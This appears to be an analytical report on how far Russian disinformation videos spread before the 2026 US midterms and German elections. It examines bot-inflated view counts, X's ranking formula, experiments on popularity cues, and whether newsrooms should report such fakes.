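The operation made many more attempts before the German elections of September 2026. ISD found 269 posts on X across 21 days between June 24 and September 1. DW, working from Antibot4Navalny's archive, had identified more than 180 fakes on X, Bluesky and TikTok by early August. ISD analyst Maristany de las Casas told DW that the impact was "really not that significant", and wrote in ISD's later study that the posts' direct reach seemed limited unless the media or others amplified them.

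If one post in 135 is a hit, 269 posts should produce about two. ISD does not report any on the scale of the USAID clip. That is slightly worse for the operators than expected, but it proves little, because at the same rate 269 posts would still produce no hits about one time in seven.

Another reason to doubt that the posts about Germany reached voters is that only seven of the 269 were in German, although most of the news outlets they imitated were German. Few people in Saxony-Anhalt are likely to get their news about a local candidate from an English-language clip on X. At least one of the targets did see the videos. Eric Stehr, a student running for the Left party there, told DW he had mixed feelings when he first saw fake videos about himself.

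The use of English may have been deliberate. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Influencers Fall for Putin’s Twisted Election Plot* supports Lautman's account of pro-Trump users spreading the German stories, and adds that the stories then travelled back to Germany. Those shares could have brought the campaign a real audience. ISD counted posts it could tie to the operation, which might not include copies on American influencers' accounts. But neither Lautman nor The Daily Beast estimates how many people the shares reached.

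### The Talarico video

Storm-1516, a separate Russian operation, spread its two October 20 videos about James Talarico by a method closer to the one used for the USAID clip. In the videos, a supposed former student accused him of sexual assault. The real former student, whose identity the operators had stolen, told Lead Stories that the accusation was false.

NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how the videos spread. An account created in September, with few followers, posted them on a Tuesday. Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. Researchers said all three had helped spread earlier Storm-1516 stories, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. Other users then shared those accounts' posts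 in replies to politicians and journalists.

Published view counts for the videos differ because they cover different things:

- Posts repeating the accusation had more than 500,000 views by Wednesday, October 21, according to Straight Arrow News, as relayed by Sellers (2026), in *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video*.
- Alethea's analysis for one of the two videos found roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours, NPR reports.
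- One post had more than 1.3 million views, according to NBC News, as relayed by Meduza.

The figures are compatible if the view counts were still rising quickly, but adding them would count many of the same views twice. The last figure is the easiest to misuse and the largest for any single post in the coverage of Russia's midterm videos.

No researcher has published a figure for how many of the 1.3 million views came from people. The fifteen bots show that someone arranged fake activity at the start, and the same people could have bought views. None of the public reports includes a minute-by-minute record that would show whether the view count surged and stopped, as Matryoshka's reportedly did.

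The evidence for a real audience is better here than for Matryoshka's clips, though. The three large accounts already had followers, and one had more than 185,000, according to Sellers. Even if all of those followers were real people and each saw the video once, they would account for only about a seventh of the views. The other two accounts, the replies and X's recommendations could have brought in many more views. An Associated Press story carried by MPR News reports that copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. Some of those shares may have been fake too, but the copies show that the video had spread beyond the account that first posted it.

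The Talarico video probably reached far more people than any of the September celebrity clips, perhaps a hundred times as many. Still, the count of 1.3 million is only an upper limit on how many people saw that one post, and far fewer of those views are known to be real than are merely plausible.

Clemson researchers have measured Storm-1516's reach without using view counts. Linvill and Patrick Warren explained the method to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview about their paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers took eleven false stories about Zelensky's luxury purchases, spread over a year and a half. Each contained a word that people had hardly ever used about Zelensky before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht".

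For each story, researchers measured the share of all X posts mentioning Zelensky that also contained the telltale word. That share was close to zero in the weeks before a story appeared and averaged about 8 percent in the week afterwards. If users wrote 50,000 posts about Zelensky in such a week, about 4,000 of them would be about the invented purchase.

This measure is stronger evidence of attention than a view counter because people have to write or share something to affect it, but it tracks discussion rather than audience size. Bots can write posts, although the researchers read a large sample to check for anything strange. The measure also counts posts debunking a story, since they contain the same word as posts from people who believe it. The eleven stories were well documented, and the best-documented stories tend to be the ones that spread, so 8 percent may be well above the average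 for all Storm-1516 stories.

Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for Matryoshka's midterm clips, though the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals would work well as a telltale word. Researchers could compare how many accounts used it with how many of those belonged to known bot networks.

### Whether one success repays the failures

Greenfield thought it ridiculous to suggest that dozens of interactions could tilt the midterms. Reason's *U.S. Voters Are 'Vulnerable' to 'Foreign Manipulation,' No Matter How Inept* made a similar argument in 2022. It mocked a New York Times article for warning that Russian efforts before that year's midterms were much smaller than in 2016 but "no less pernicious", and complained that the warnings stayed just as strong when the campaigns shrank.

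"Negligible" is about right as a description of the September clips. Even the illustrative estimate of a few thousand viewers per post assumes all the engagement was genuine.

Researchers who study these operations mostly accept the low numbers but disagree about what they mean. Joseph Bodnar of ISD told Oremus and Jiménez, "If one out of 100 videos gets traction, that's a win". Linvill compared the operators to people throwing spaghetti at a wall. He co-authored an April 2025 paper which found that AI let such operators produce more content faster without making it less credible to readers. ISD saw the same approach in Germany, where one Matryoshka account made four quite different accusations against a single candidate in three weeks.

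On this view, an average is the wrong way to judge the campaign. In a hypothetical case where 134 clips reach 1,000 people each and one reaches 2 million, the typical clip fails, but the one success supplies more than 90 percent of the audience. The USAID case roughly followed this pattern. Storm-1516 has also had a lucky break. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that Bloomberg identified more than 190 of its fabrications, and that JD Vance, the US vice president, had repeated one of them.

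The researchers' reply is a good reason to keep watching Matryoshka, but a possible future hit doesn't mean that more people saw the midterm clips that have already failed. By "traction," Bodnar means that many people saw or shared something. Musk was already posting a series of attacks on USAID when the fake clip appeared, and his government cost-cutting team had led the agency's dismantling. The clip gave his followers another false reason to dislike the agency, but it can hardly have caused the earlier decision to dismantle it.

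The USAID case also provides little evidence that view bots helped the videos reach real people. The clip spread because people with large real followings shared it, and nothing in the published account suggests that a high view count led them to do so.

### No demonstrated effect on a race

No public evidence shows that a Matryoshka clip, or the Talarico video, changed the result of any race on November 3. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that the Clemson paper looked at whether the Russians had changed what people talked about, while earlier research had looked at voting and individual behaviour. The paper does not assess effects on election results.

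In the second half of the title of *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico*, published on election day, Shalev (2026) told readers they would find out that night whether the fakes had worked. An election result cannot show that, because Talarico could have lost even if the video made no difference, or won even if it lost him some votes. Much else was also happening in the race. Sellers puts Musk's spending against Talarico alone at nearly $190 million.

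To show an effect, researchers would need to compare how people who saw a clip voted with how otherwise similar people who did not see it voted. They cannot do this without knowing who saw the clips. An effect on turnout would be even harder to find, because vote totals do not show why people stayed home. Lisa Kaplan, the founder of Alethea, told NPR that Russian posts late in a campaign are meant more to affect whether people vote, by stirring up anger or fear, than to change their views. The September clips fit that description, since they asked people not to vote for Democrats.

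If all 8,000 viewers in the upper illustrative estimate for a September post were Democratic voters in one state, and one in a hundred stayed at home because of the clip, the party would lose 80 votes. If half of the Talarico post's 1.3 million views came from different people, a tenth of those people were Texas voters, and one in a hundred of those voters changed their vote or stayed at home because of the video, it would have affected 650 people. Every one of these fractions is a guess, and the second set could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The September clips would need an extraordinary coincidence to decide a Senate race. The Talarico video could matter only if the result was extremely close or the video was far more persuasive than political messages usually are.

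Linvill, who has followed these campaigns for years, doubts that they change many minds. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told NPR, but he added that the operations could reinforce what people already believe.

### What researchers can no longer see

Better data would narrow most of these estimates, but outsiders have less of it than they used to. Oremus and Jiménez report that X and Meta have shut down tools researchers relied on, and that lawsuits, congressional hearings and online harassment have discouraged independent work. The Trump administration has closed government units that tracked foreign disinformation, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center, and in 2025 it began cancelling grants for misinformation research. Bodnar said the center had identified state-backed campaigns, and researchers could then link other operations to them.

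For a study of audience size, the loss of data from X matters most. Researchers could once collect posts in bulk more cheaply and easily through the company's data service. The Clemson team instead used commercial tools that count posts containing a given word but may not provide the text. These tools can count mentions of a word like "Cartier", but they can't show who saw a video, because watching a video doesn't produce a post. They are also of limited use for separating people from bots, which requires looking at individual accounts.

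Poor access leaves room for bad claims in both directions. In October 2026, a story spread that Ukrainian drone strikes on data centres of Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced many Russian bots. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, found that the story drew on a real event and an authentic chart of falling automated traffic, but that much of the supposed confirmation came from people who felt social media had become more pleasant. If outsiders struggle to tell whether whole bot networks have gone quiet, they have little chance of counting the real people who viewed one post.

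ISD's samples of 135 and 269 posts are also limited to those its analysts found and could attribute to the operation. A clip that an ordinary user downloads and reposts may have none of the account features that analysts look for, so the copies with the most genuine viewers may be the hardest to find. Antibot4Navalny supplied the archive for DW's count, the post links for The Insider's report and the first warning that led to MS NOW's report. Because the three reports share a source, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate searches would be.

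By late on October 21, X had suspended the account that first posted the Talarico videos and one of the large accounts that spread them, and the other two large accounts had taken down their posts. The removals probably kept some people from seeing the accusation, but anyone who now wants to check the view counts, or see who replied and whether they were real, has to rely on what researchers saved in the first day and a half.

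## Whether a high view count wins belief or wider distribution

An apparent count of 200,000 views could make even a small audience readier to believe or share a clip, or it could lead X to show the clip to more people. Experiments on persuasion have produced conflicting results, and the main ones tested downloads, votes and likes instead of views. The evidence on distribution is clearer. X's published ranking formula does not rank posts higher for total views, and a high count may even deprive a new post of one of its few chances to reach strangers.

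### The argument that fake views persuade

A view count is a popularity cue, a visible number or sign from which people infer that others have watched or approved of something. The bandwagon effect is the tendency to favour something because it seems popular. Fake views can produce a bandwagon effect only if four things are true:

1. Real people come across the post.
2. They notice its view count.
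3. They take the count as genuine, or at least as a rough sign of popularity.
4. The count makes them more likely to believe the clip or share it.

Each condition reduces the number of people the view count can influence. Suppose 8,000 real people see a post, the upper illustrative estimate for the most popular of the early September clips. If half of them notice the count and half of those trust it, it can influence 2,000 people. If one in 200 of them would have liked or shared the clip anyway, that is ten people, and if the count raised that rate by a third, it would add about three more. The fractions are guesses, though the best-known field experiment found an increase of roughly a third from a faked vote.

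### Seeing, noticing and trusting the number

A high view count cannot bring anyone to a post by itself, because people see the number only once the post is on their screen. But inflation can make the count high soon after publication. One of the German-election posts had a six-figure count within minutes, so almost anyone who found it later saw the inflated number.

It is much less certain that people notice the view count. X shows it in a row with the replies, reposts and likes, under a video that already features a famous face and a broadcaster's logo. Nobody has published data on how many viewers of Matryoshka's clips looked at the count.

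People who do notice a view count may still trust it too much. Fake crowds are much older than social media. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the examples of claques, people hired to applaud or heckle in theatres, and shill bidders, who push up auction prices with false bids. It also explains that following a crowd can be sensible, as when a visitor to an unfamiliar city picks a busy restaurant to benefit from what other diners know. That works only if the diners chose the restaurant for themselves, and accounts in a bot network don't make their own choices. The study found that people still herd when they interact with bots, so knowing that bots exist may not be much protection.

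On Matryoshka's posts, however, the other numbers are often inconsistent with the view count. The German-election post, with 110,200 views and 405 likes, looks popular from its view count alone, but a reader who checks the other numbers might wonder why nobody replied.

### What the experiments found

Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the classic test of popularity counts in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the song and band names, while others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so they could watch the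 same market develop eight times.

In all eight worlds, visible counts made the popular songs more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than they were among people who saw no counts. The counts also made success harder to predict, since a song could do well in one world and poorly in another. But the songs that people liked best without seeing any counts rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well.

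It is easy to influence whether someone downloads a free, unknown song. Few participants probably had an opinion about the bands beforehand, whereas most American voters already have one about the Democratic Party. The download counts were also genuine, so the experiment shows how people respond to popularity but not whether they can recognize fake counts.

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit over five months, according to MIT News. Random assignment was essential because a comment with a high score may simply be a good comment. A fake positive vote made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average. Fake negative votes had no comparable effect because users corrected them. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013),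 described the result as "path dependence", meaning that early ratings influence later ones.

Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to an inflated view counter, because real users of a working site responded to a tampered number. But a vote expresses approval, while a view shows only that a post appeared on someone's screen, whether or not they liked it. Also, 200,000 views on an account with no history might raise suspicion, which a single extra vote would not. The effect also varied by topic, according to the longer summary on The Living Library, so the average may not hold for election videos.

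Later experiments with false votes gave smaller or different results. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), a University of Notre Dame study, found that random positive votes raised the final ratings of posts by 11 percent. A researcher who described similar tests to Inverse said that upvoting a comment had no effect, but downvoting it sharply lowered its final score. These comment results are nearly the reverse of what Muchnik and colleagues found. The effect of a false vote seems to depend heavily on the site and on what people are voting on.

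*Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation* (Avram, Micallef and colleagues, 2020) used an online game, Fakey, that looks more like a news feed. Players saw real news articles, half from mainstream outlets and half from sources with a record of publishing false or misleading material. Each article showed a random number presented as its combined likes and shares. Players could like, share, fact-check or skip each article. Over 19 months, about 8,600 people, 78 percent of them from the United States, saw around 120,000 articles.

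Players liked or shared articles from low-credibility sources more often, and checked them less often, when the displayed engagement number was higher. The correlation between the engagement level and the rate of liking or sharing was 0.97, but Avram and colleagues calculated it after sorting the articles by engagement level into at most seven groups. The type of correlation they used measures only how consistently the rate rises from one group to the next, not how much it rises. Their comparison between users gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Going by its test statistics, the displayed number probably explained about 2 or 3 percent of the variation in how often players liked or shared the low-credibility articles.

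The game's rules may also have created part of the effect. Players earned points for liking or sharing mainstream articles and for fact-checking the others. Players unsure of an article's source could treat a high engagement number as a clue to the right answer, without finding the article any more convincing. Avram and colleagues acknowledge that a game is not a real platform, but see no reason why its warnings about misinformation would have distorted the results on engagement numbers.

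On the scale used in the Fakey study, a count is low if it is under 100, medium from 100 to 100,000, and high above that. The German-election post had a high number of views but only a medium number of likes. The first midterm clips drew dozens of interactions, which is low on the measure that the game tested. If Fakey is a good guide to behaviour on X, the operators should have put more effort into faking likes and reposts.

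A newer experiment found no reliable effect. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) tested headlines shown either without engagement numbers or with low, medium or high numbers of likes, shares and comments. Across about 21,000 ratings, the numbers did not significantly affect how accurate people thought a headline was (p = 0.19). Their willingness to share it showed a weak trend (p = 0.069), but no two of the four conditions differed significantly.

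The study was large enough to detect an effect, but the engagement level explained only about 0.02 percent of the variation in perceived accuracy and 0.03 percent of the variation in willingness to share. Even if these small differences were real, they would hardly matter for one clip with a few thousand viewers. Credibility signals from AI had more influence than engagement did. People may rely on a popularity number mainly when they have no better cues, and a clip with a CNN logo and a celebrity's voice gives them other cues.

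The 2025 experiment is also the only one of these that asked people directly whether something was accurate. The others measured downloads, votes, likes and shares, and people can share a story without believing it. So there is only weak evidence that popularity numbers increase belief, and better but inconsistent evidence that they sometimes increase sharing.

None of these experiments varied the view count. A view is probably a weaker cue than a like because it does not imply approval, though a high count might suggest that a story is important or that everyone has heard it. A direct test would show people the same fake clip with 900 views, with 200,000 views and a handful of likes, and with 200,000 views and thousands of likes. If people ignored the large view count unless the likes matched it, the inflated numbers on Matryoshka's posts would do almost nothing to persuade them.

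### Judging a post and finding it

A popularity number can change what people think of a post, and on some sites it can also change how many people find it. Research on herding often combines these effects, as one version of the song experiment did. In that version, Salganik and colleagues listed the songs with visible download counts in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top, so a high count also put a song where people were likely to look first. In the other version, they placed the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each participant, so a high count could affect only how someone judged a song.

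Inequality and unpredictability were both greater with the ranked column. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to a stronger social signal, but easier discovery probably contributed too. The vote experiments on posts have the same complication. Inverse's interviewee said that upvoted posts were 25 percent more likely to reach the front page, where many more people could see and vote on them.

Fake views would bring Matryoshka the same benefit if X worked like the ranked column and moved posts up as their view counts rose.

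### How X ranks a post

X's default feed, called For You, mixes posts from accounts that a user follows with posts from strangers. X (2026) explained how it works in documentation that accompanied a release of its code in May. When someone opens the feed, the system gathers candidate posts and removes some of them, including duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A model based on Grok, the AI system made by Musk's company xAI, then estimates how likely this particular user is to react to each post in various ways. The post's score is

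Score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

where P(actionᵢ) is the estimated probability that the user will take a certain action, such as replying, and wᵢ is the weight that X gives to that action. The listed actions include liking, reposting, watching a video, pausing on a post and reporting it. The post's total number of views does not appear in the formula.

X released the weights on August 13, 2026, about a month before the midterm campaign began. TechCrunch's report on the release, excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, says that the new code included the settings for different signals. Foreground Digital, in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's reading of the code, lists them. These are the ones that matter most here:

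| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Watching a video that lasts at least ten seconds | 0.05 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The entry for watching a video rewards a post when the model predicts that this user will watch, regardless of how many people already have. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another outside reading of the code, explains that the weights for likes and reports also apply to predictions, not to reactions that have already happened. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, a widespread claim based on dividing 234 by 0.5.

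Suppose the model predicts a 1 percent chance that a user will like a Matryoshka clip, a 0.1 percent chance that they will reply and a 0.01 percent chance that they will report it. The chances of a like and a reply each add 0.005 to the score, and the chance of a report subtracts 0.0234. Counting only these three actions, the total is negative, so the system would rank the clip below every post with a score of zero or higher. If the chance of a report were 0.001 percent, the total would be positive. In either case, the calculation would not use the clip's existing 200,000 views.

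X kept adjusting the weights during the campaign. Mick, a user who follows the code releases, puts the penalty for "not interested" at −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −55.72 in early December in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted in an analysis of the code that Twitter released in 2023 that platforms often adjust their weights. None of the changes that Mick describes adds a reward for total views.

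X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user does not follow by 0.75, which is not a severe handicap. The filters may be a bigger problem for Matryoshka. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 visibility checks that apply only to posts from accounts the user does not follow, and describes a spam filter for such posts that X tunes to catch as much as possible, even if it makes more mistakes. If an account has only two followers, these checks and the spam filter apply to nearly everyone who might see its posts.

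A place in the For You feed would be valuable to the campaign. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, which suggests that turning the feed on can shift people's opinions in a conservative direction and that the shift persists after they return to a chronological feed. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that the system wrongly treats outrage as interest. A lurid accusation against a Democrat might therefore do well in the feed without any bots. If it did, the reason would be the reactions the system predicted, not the number of views.

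### Where a view total could still matter

The published code uses a post's existing views in one place, where a low count helps. New posts from small accounts have little chance of entering the feed in the normal way, so X can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the fifteenth or sixteenth position in a user's feed. A new seed account should qualify if its post passes the filters.

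Inflating the views could end that opportunity almost immediately. A post that gains 200,000 views in an hour passes 1,000 in about 18 seconds, on average. The code readings do not establish whether X removes suspected bot views from the number it checks. If X leaves them in, the operators lose free exposure to real people. If X removes them, the fake views make no difference.

According to Mick, by early December X was giving this kind of trial to new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers, and testing each post only on people who read its language. The trial would still suit an English-language clip aimed at Americans, as long as the clip's view count stayed low.

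Existing views or likes might also affect the predictions. codepointer read an earlier version of the code in January 2026 and concluded in *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* that a post's score can change as it gains engagement, for example from 100 likes to 500. This seems to conflict with *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which found no like count in the scoring formula. Both could be right, because a formula without counts can still use probabilities from a model that takes counts as input. X's documentation leaves unclear whether the model does so. It mentions a component that fetches engagement counts for candidate posts, but it also says that X has removed every hand-designed feature and relies on the model to learn from users' histories.

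Even codepointer's reading uses likes as its example, not views. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg (Leibniz-HBI), a researcher at the institute explains that the model learned in training to treat posts with many likes, replies or reposts as potentially interesting to others. Fake likes and reposts are therefore a more plausible way to manipulate distribution than fake views. Matryoshka's amplifier accounts also add fake likes and reposts, but far fewer than fake views.

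If X's system does compare views with reactions, a post with many views and almost no engagement should look like one that people scroll past. Suppose 100 real people see a clip and two like it, a rate of 2 percent. If bots then add 800 views and no likes, the rate falls to about 0.2 percent. The code includes an optional method that chooses new posts by their estimated like rates and would presumably be less likely to choose posts with inflated views, but X has it switched off by default.

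Bots might do better by imitating interest, for example by leaving a video playing to generate watch time, which the system gives a small weight. However, the model bases its predictions on each user's own history, so a bot's behaviour may mostly affect what the model predicts for that bot. X has also not published enough about its training data to show whether bots influence the model when they open a post directly instead of finding it in the feed.

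On YouTube, it is hard to tell from the outside whether a high view count wins belief or wider distribution. *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues, 2022) tracked the view counts of 270,133 videos from French news and politics channels over 17 months to find when YouTube removed fake views. YouTube did so on 61 percent of the videos, but only about 10 percent of the removals came before a video had received 80 percent of its real views, so inflated counts had plenty of time to influence viewers or recommendations.

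Castaldo and colleagues found that YouTube channels with more fake views also had more real ones, roughly in proportion. Fake views may have attracted real viewers, or large channels may have attracted more bots. The researchers could not tell which came first, because YouTube does not disclose when fake views arrive. Outsiders also lack this data for X, but they can check X's formula, which does not include a view total.

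That formula may not fully describe how X ranks posts. Several commenters on Slashdot doubted that X runs exactly the code it publishes, and outsiders can't confirm that it does. The full model that produces the predictions could also have learned associations that nobody can read in the code. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X described the August release as the code that affects visibility in the For You timeline, so search results may work differently. These are reasons for some caution, but they are not evidence that fake views help a post spread.

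### What the stalled counters imply

If the high view count had persuaded real people, views should have kept coming after the bots stopped, because some viewers would have shared the clip and some of the people they reached would have shared it again. Muchnik and colleagues observed this kind of accumulation after a single false vote. Views should also have continued for a while if the count had led X to recommend the clip. The sudden stop and the missing likes suggest that neither happened on a large scale.

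The fact that the count stopped rising would be weaker evidence if X caused it by restricting the clips, because viewers would not have had a fair chance to respond to the number. A modest effect could also go unnoticed. The three extra shares in the example with 8,000 viewers might bring in a few dozen people, too few to show on a counter that reads 200K.

Low engagement also has two possible explanations that look the same to outside observers. Perhaps few real people saw the clips, so the inflated count had almost no one to persuade. Or perhaps several thousand people saw them, noticed the view count and did not care. Only the second would be evidence that fake views fail to persuade.

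The totals also can't show what any one person made of a clip. Someone can believe an accusation without liking the post, or mention it to a friend without leaving a trace on X. For an operation that depends on rare successes like the USAID clip, the average viewer may not matter much. If a high view count made one person with a large following slightly more willing to repost a clip, that could matter more than thousands of ordinary views, but no published evidence shows that this has happened.

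## What inflated counts could gain from reporters, fact-checkers and sponsors

An inflated view count could help Matryoshka even if no voter believed or shared a clip. A journalist might decide that a fake with 200,000 views deserves an article, which could reach far more people than the clip did. Whoever pays for the operation might take the views as proof that the money was well spent. People who read about vast numbers of bots might come to think that Russia can steer any online argument.

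There is good evidence that the operators want press attention, but little of that evidence concerns view counts. It is unknown what their sponsors see, and the idea that the operation benefits from a reputation for power is mostly inference.

### Asking journalists to look

The operators have approached newsrooms directly since at least August 2023. By the spring of 2024, CheckFirst and Reset Tech had collected 221 anonymous emails sent to 20 organisations. The senders posed as concerned citizens, nearly always used Gmail accounts, and asked recipients to check whether a story was true.

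On X, some accounts were used to get journalists' attention. After a seed account posted a fake, a second account, which the researchers call a "pinger", replied to posts by news organisations and fact-checkers with a link to it. In February 2024, one pinger wrote 128 replies aimed at more than 140 organisations within a few hours. The network targeted more than 800 organisations in over 75 countries this way. Nearly 70 percent of the targeted accounts belonged to journalists, news outlets or fact-checkers, which suggests that reaching voters was not the operation's only aim.

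A journalist who looked into one of these stories would find it in several places. The operators posted it first on Russian-language Telegram channels, then on Kremlin-aligned websites, then on X, and sent the emails last. They often told a single story through a video, a photo of graffiti and a screenshot of a fake article. CheckFirst and Reset Tech believe the aim was to make the story appear to be spreading on its own. A high view count could add to that impression, because a journalist who sees 110,000 views has less reason to suspect that nobody is interested in the story.

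However, the operation got into the news without six-figure counts. In mid-2024, the researchers found 250 articles by fact-checkers and established media for about 50 of the fakes. They estimated that a search covering their whole collection would find at least two to three times as many. The election videos that DFRLab examined that November still had fewer than 7,000 views each. The emails also contained 175 links to Telegram and only 53 to X, so most of the links did not lead to an X view counter.

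The operators seem to welcome articles that call their stories false. In February 2024, a journalist at the German newsroom CORRECTIV answered one of the emails with an assessment of the stories in it. The sender thanked CORRECTIV and asked whether its work could be "seen by as many people as possible". CheckFirst and Reset Tech say this proves that the operators want coverage whether or not it debunks the story. One email doesn't quite prove that, since someone posing as a concerned citizen might have written the same thing to stay in character. But the interpretation fits the hundreds of other messages, which asked professional debunkers to look at obvious fakes.

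Recorded Future cited the same 250 articles when it credited the operation with "moderate success" in its first months. The emails continued, and CheckFirst recorded more than 700 between September 2024 and mid-2025, though some of the increase could be due to more newsrooms forwarding them.

The best reason to doubt that the approach still works comes from fact-checkers in southeastern Europe, who describe in SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* how they stopped falling for it. Jordi Ilić of the Croatian site Faktograf recalled that the first few emails looked like genuine inquiries. Then suspicious attachments and Telegram links arrived, fact-checkers warned one another, and staff learned to recognise and ignore the messages. Vesna Radojević of the Serbian site Raskrikavanje called the emails "a pretty stereotypical bot job". They were always in English and sounded alike, which made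 them easier to recognise.

Ilić also pointed out that other newsrooms may not realise they are dealing with manipulation. If inflated views help the operation with the press at all, they probably help most with editors who have never heard of Matryoshka and judge a clip by its view count.

Reporters do quote such view counts. In 2024 The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted a count of more than 100,000 views in four hours for an X post with a video of a fake New York billboard making false claims about Kamala Harris's policies. The article was about Russian disinformation, so the count did not make the claims look true, but it may have made the people behind the video look effective. Readers could not tell how many of the views were real.

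### What brought the midterm clips into the news

The September 2026 coverage began with an alert from Antibot4Navalny, followed by reports from MS NOW and The Insider. Meduza also traces the early reports to the group's alert. Antibot4Navalny follows the network's accounts, so it can presumably spot a new clip before it has many views.

If the operators inflated the views to make the clips seem newsworthy, the tactic failed with MS NOW, which found almost no engagement and published anyway. The story was newsworthy because a Russian operation had attributed invented statements to Hollywood actors under CNN's logo two months before an election. The use of Julia Roberts probably attracted more coverage than 50,000 views could.

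The view counts may still have had a small effect on coverage. An editor who receives an alert is likely to ask whether anyone is watching, and the four posts that Antibot4Navalny found on September 10 already had at least 44,000 views each. No newsroom has published its reasons for covering the clips. A fair test would compare how much coverage high-count and low-count fakes received, using all the fakes the group flagged over several months, but nobody seems to have done this.

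By October the counts themselves were in the news. Bloomberg's report, relayed by Meduza, attributed the views to fake engagement. The inflation therefore earned the operation some extra coverage, but readers of that coverage learned that the numbers were worthless.

The operators also make fakes about the people who expose them. On April 17, 2026, US senators Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, wrote to ask Meta and Google to do more against Russian interference in Armenia's parliamentary election. Matryoshka responded with a series of videos, according to The Insider's *Kremlin bot network Matryoshka answers U.S. senators' appeal to Meta and Google*. One claimed that the senators were buying up Armenian farmland. Another used an invented quotation in which the editor-in-chief of Bloomberg News called the senators hypocrites. A third claimed that VIGINUM, the French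 agency that monitors foreign digital interference, had found no Russian disinformation in five years and was suing the Senate committee.

Fakes like these give well-known institutions a reason to respond, and a denial from a government agency or a large news organisation can itself become a story. In this case, though, The Insider again learned of the videos from Antibot4Navalny. The episode is good evidence that the operators follow what officials say about Russian interference and can quickly turn it into new material, but it doesn't indicate that the videos' view counts won them any coverage.

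The forged clips of Brandy Zadrozny follow the same pattern. In them, the MS NOW reporter seemed to retract her story about the midterm campaign. Shalev, the only source for the clips, concludes that operators who forge videos of the people debunking them expect to be caught and have decided that it doesn't matter. The operators may instead have hoped that some people would believe the retraction. Either way, MS NOW faced a dilemma, because correcting the record would mean telling its audience about another fake.

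This tactic predates the midterm campaign. In 2024, CheckFirst and Reset Tech described a video with the logo of the French outlet 20 Minutes. The video accused a France 24 fact-checker of paying for graffiti that mocked Zelensky so that the channel could blame Russia.

### Whether to report a fake

Zadrozny's problem is common. Reporting a fake warns the public but also introduces the fake to people who would otherwise never have seen it.

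Reporting has helped in some cases. Fact-checkers in southeastern Europe warned one another about the emails, which is a large part of why the emails stopped working on them. Public reports can protect editors and voters in the same way, and they give the people whose faces and voices the operators stole a chance to say that the statements are false. In its response to the 2024 findings, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network argued that such campaigns target fact-checkers because their work matters, and it stressed the value of working together (EFCSN, 2024). On that view, stopping reporting would give the operators one of the things they want.

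The first argument against reporting is that the operators keep asking for coverage. CheckFirst and Reset Tech also point to the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a false claim after encountering it several times. A debunk has to repeat the claim to some extent. Debunking takes time too, and the researchers found that fact-checkers often duplicated one another's work, publishing dozens of articles about some of the stories.

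The size of a fake's real audience affects whether an article about it corrects more people than it misleads. Roughly, the article corrects about N · b · c people, where N is the number of real people who saw the fake, b is the share of them who believed it, and c is the share of those believers whom the article reaches and convinces. It misleads about R · m people, where R is the number of readers who had not seen the fake and m is the share of them who believe it after reading the article.

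Suppose 8,000 people saw a clip, 5 percent believed it, and an article debunking it would correct a tenth of those believers, or 40 people. If the article also reached 100,000 people who hadn't seen the clip and misled one in a thousand of them, it would mislead 100 people, and the newsroom would do better not to cover the clip. But under the same assumptions, an editor who mistook the 110,200 views on the German-election post for real viewers would expect to correct 551 people and would publish.

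None of the percentages was measured, and m could be much lower for a careful article. The calculation also supports covering a fake that has really spread. If half of the 1.3 million views on the Talarico post came from different people, the same assumptions give 3,250 people corrected and 100 misled.

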